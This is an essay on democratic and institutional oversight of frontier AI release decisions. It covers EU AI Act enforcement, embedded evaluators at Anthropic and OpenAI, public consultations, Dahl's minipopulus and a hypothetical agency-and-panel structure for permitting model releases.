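Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to dangers it has missed.

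A long chain of accountability connects voters to the people who test models under the EU AI Act. Elected governments and the European Parliament adopted the Act. Parliament can dismiss the Commission as a whole, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions. The mandate is weaker, because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" without stating how much risk is too much.

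A developer does not need the Commission's permission before selling a model, so in the release case the Commission might act only after customers have the model, which is too late if they have downloaded it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it is debatable how far that exclusion protects a dangerous training run.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

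In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading AI company, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. He said they should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals.

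Anthropic gave six METR evaluators such access in October, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings. Under the earlier terms, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to block that review for METR or redact any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

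METR then studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

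The report that Anthropic could not veto had far more missing from it than the earlier review, which Anthropic could veto. A likely reason is that its evaluators had seen much more, while the earlier review relied only on a document Anthropic had written. METR's conclusions may well be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which fits best.

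OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a particular set of questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

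Apollo is also not allowed to publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This restriction could matter a great deal, because a worried engineer may be the first to notice a problem and the only witness to it.

Neither company's evaluators can stop a release. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking law, told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to end an activity, replace its managers or close, while AI evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Albert Ziegler, whose team tests unreleased models at the security firm XBOW, agreed that his team has no veto but said evaluators can force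 a company to make an informed decision, according to 凤凰网, which also relayed Hill's interview.

| Arrangement | Who sets the task | Who can replace the experts | What the public sees | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Elected government | Government, when terms end | Votes, minutes and letters | The committee itself |
| UK nuclear regulator | Parliament | Ministers, who appoint its chair | Main decisions and reasons | The regulator |
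| German works council's AI expert | Works council | Works council, if the employer agrees on terms | Usually nothing | The council, on some uses of AI at work |
| European Commission | EU legislature | European Parliament, by dismissing the Commission | Decisions without trade secrets | The Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted | Anthropic |
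| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo and OpenAI, by agreement | OpenAI | Two reports, with possible redactions | OpenAI |

The evaluators are still valuable because they supply independent checking that an outside body would struggle to provide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. A test of the finished product would miss both the internal use and the monitoring. A public agency would need evaluators with the same access, but it would have to employ them itself.

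### Consultations that bind nobody

AI companies have also asked the public what their models should do. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of collecting people's views. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model. Anthropic used the results to train a research model and later used one of the principles in a model it released.

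*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels framework, for how much power such exercises transfer. The framework is modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The examples in the table apply it to the release case.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide alone |
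| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives its opinion when executives ask |
| 2 | Writes a decision that stands unless the company vetoes it by a set procedure | The panel writes a release rule, which executives may reject on stated grounds |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Executives must follow the panel's rule if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | Any model that can attack hospitals goes to a panel |
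| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Democratic bodies change the trigger themselves |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's project at Level 1, along with the forums Meta has held on AI. Anthropic could have reached Level 2 by fixing in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about individual posts, is at Level 4 for those cases, but it was not designed to represent the public. A high level therefore does not guarantee democracy. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a badly informed panel could lock in a bad decision, so they would also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself and the public's trust.

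Some writers think the case for sharing power is strongest where a decision harms third parties who cannot easily opt out and the effects are large enough to make sharing power worthwhile. One of their examples is the safety standards a model must meet before release.

A more hostile critic from the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, compares OpenAI's programme to market research, since participants only gave advice and the company made its release decisions separately. The public's suggestions for Anthropic's model included "AI should be more convenient", which the critic blames on organisers who had explained too little. The critic is right that these consultations are not binding, and Ovadya and colleagues would agree. The two sides disagree about whether Level 1 is a useful first step or a distraction. That depends on whether companies go further, and so far their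 best-known consultations have not extended to release decisions.

### Dahl's citizen body

To better inform the public's side, Robert Dahl proposed in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens, drawn by lot, who would study one issue for up to a year. They could meet mostly remotely, hold hearings and commission research, with help from specialist advisers and a staff. Their conclusion would represent what the public would think if it had time to learn about the subject. Dahl meant the body to complement elected legislatures, not replace them.

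A minipopulus has a year to learn, far longer than the few days most citizens' assemblies get, and its members are chosen by lot, so they have no election to win. But a year is much too long for deciding on a single release. Lafont would also object that the rest of the public would not have studied the issue and would have to defer to a thousand strangers as blindly as to experts. This objection is strong if the minipopulus has the final say, and weaker if it advises an elected legislature that has to debate the proposal in public. The minipopulus is therefore better suited to writing the specialists' mandate than to deciding individual cases.

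### The release case under a delegated structure

Suppose a country wants to combine these arrangements before the developer in the release case finishes its model. A citizen body like Dahl's hears from patients, hospitals, developers and security specialists. It recommends that no single release carry more than a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals, with a further limit on the total risk from all releases in a year. The legislature debates and adopts the limits. It also places the burden of uncertainty on developers, who may not release a model unless the evidence puts the risk below the limit.

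A public agency measures the risk. It employs its own testers, who have access to the model from the start of training, and pays them from a charge on all large developers. A second team, which the agency does not choose, repeats the most important tests. Both teams report a range and explain how they counted borderline results. They put the risk of a general release between 0.05 and 0.8 percent, and the risk of selling only to vetted hospitals between 0.005 and 0.05 percent.

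The head of the agency can immediately block a release or pause a training run. Here the agency allows the restricted release but blocks the general one, because the range extends above the limit. The developer's own board may be more cautious than the agency, since nobody can force it to sell. Worker representatives can demand that the agency investigate a problem and answer in writing, so engineers can raise warnings without going through management.

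A review panel then has 30 days to examine the agency's reasons. Most of its members are citizens drawn by lot, others come from hospitals and the developer's workforce, and the panel has its own expert. Christensen and colleagues describe a similar proposal by John Stuart Mill, in which legal experts would draft laws and parliament could accept, reject or return them. The panel has the same three options for a permit. It can also ask the agency to reconsider a refusal, but it cannot grant a permit itself. The expertise objection has much less force against a power that can only block releases. In this case, the panel returns the permit because the vetting rules would exclude rural clinics, and the agency responds by letting groups of clinics share a security team.

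Some months later, the developer has improved the safeguards to stop 99 attempts in 100. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts now has an 18 percent chance of getting through, down from 88 percent. If the agency finds the whole range below the limit, it can allow a general release. The developer can challenge a refusal in court by arguing that the agency exceeded its mandate, and the legislature can change the limit or replace the agency's head.

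No agency could honestly give ranges this narrow today. The agency would probably have to translate the limit into something it can measure, such as the share of attempts the safeguards must stop. That translation depends on guesses about the number of attackers, so it should be public and the panel should be able to send it back. Patients in other countries would also have no vote unless their governments joined the structure.

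### Speed, secrecy, capture and rubber-stamping

Delay can be harmful, but much of the slow work can be done in advance. The citizen body would finish its year of study before anyone submitted a particular model, and an agency that already had a test network like AISI's could get results quickly. The panel's 30 days would still add delay. In an emergency, such as an ongoing attack that the model could help stop, the agency might permit restricted use at once and have the panel review it afterwards. An order to stop would need no waiting period.

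Secrecy is harder to deal with, but few panel members need to read the list of previously unknown flaws a model found in hospital software. Members need to know how many flaws there are, how serious they are and how sure the testers are. Trade secrets raise a different problem because, Reuters reports, what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Developers should therefore not make the final decision on redactions. The agency and the panel's expert could see everything under a duty of confidentiality, and a judge could settle disputes about what the public may read.

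Publishing everything could also make the experts less candid. Christensen and colleagues cite a study finding that members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less willing to voice dissent once their discussions became public. The agency could publish its reasons, votes and written dissents but keep its discussions private.

Capture by the industry is probably the most serious danger. Hill concedes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics have accused them of being too close to the banks. Testers who hope for a job at a developer may also hesitate to block a release. Banning them from moving to a developer for some years would help, but it might also drive away good candidates, because few other employers need their skills. A second team with a different source of income would make capture harder, provided the two teams' members are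 not close friends. Citizens drawn by lot have no career in the industry to protect, but a company could still influence them by choosing the witnesses they hear, so hospitals and critics should be able to call their own witnesses.

Finally, the panel might approve whatever the agency puts in front of it. Frequent agreement does not prove this, because good testers will usually be right. The panel would be better able to object if every dissenting tester could write to it directly and its expert could order further tests. An auditor working for the legislature could also check whether the panel is paying attention by occasionally giving it a practice report with a planted error, such as counting half-answered requests as successful refusals. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending fake weapons through the machines. If neither the panel nor its expert noticed the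 error, the legislature would know that its control over the agency was weaker than it looked, and could give the panel more time or a better expert before a real release depended on its review.
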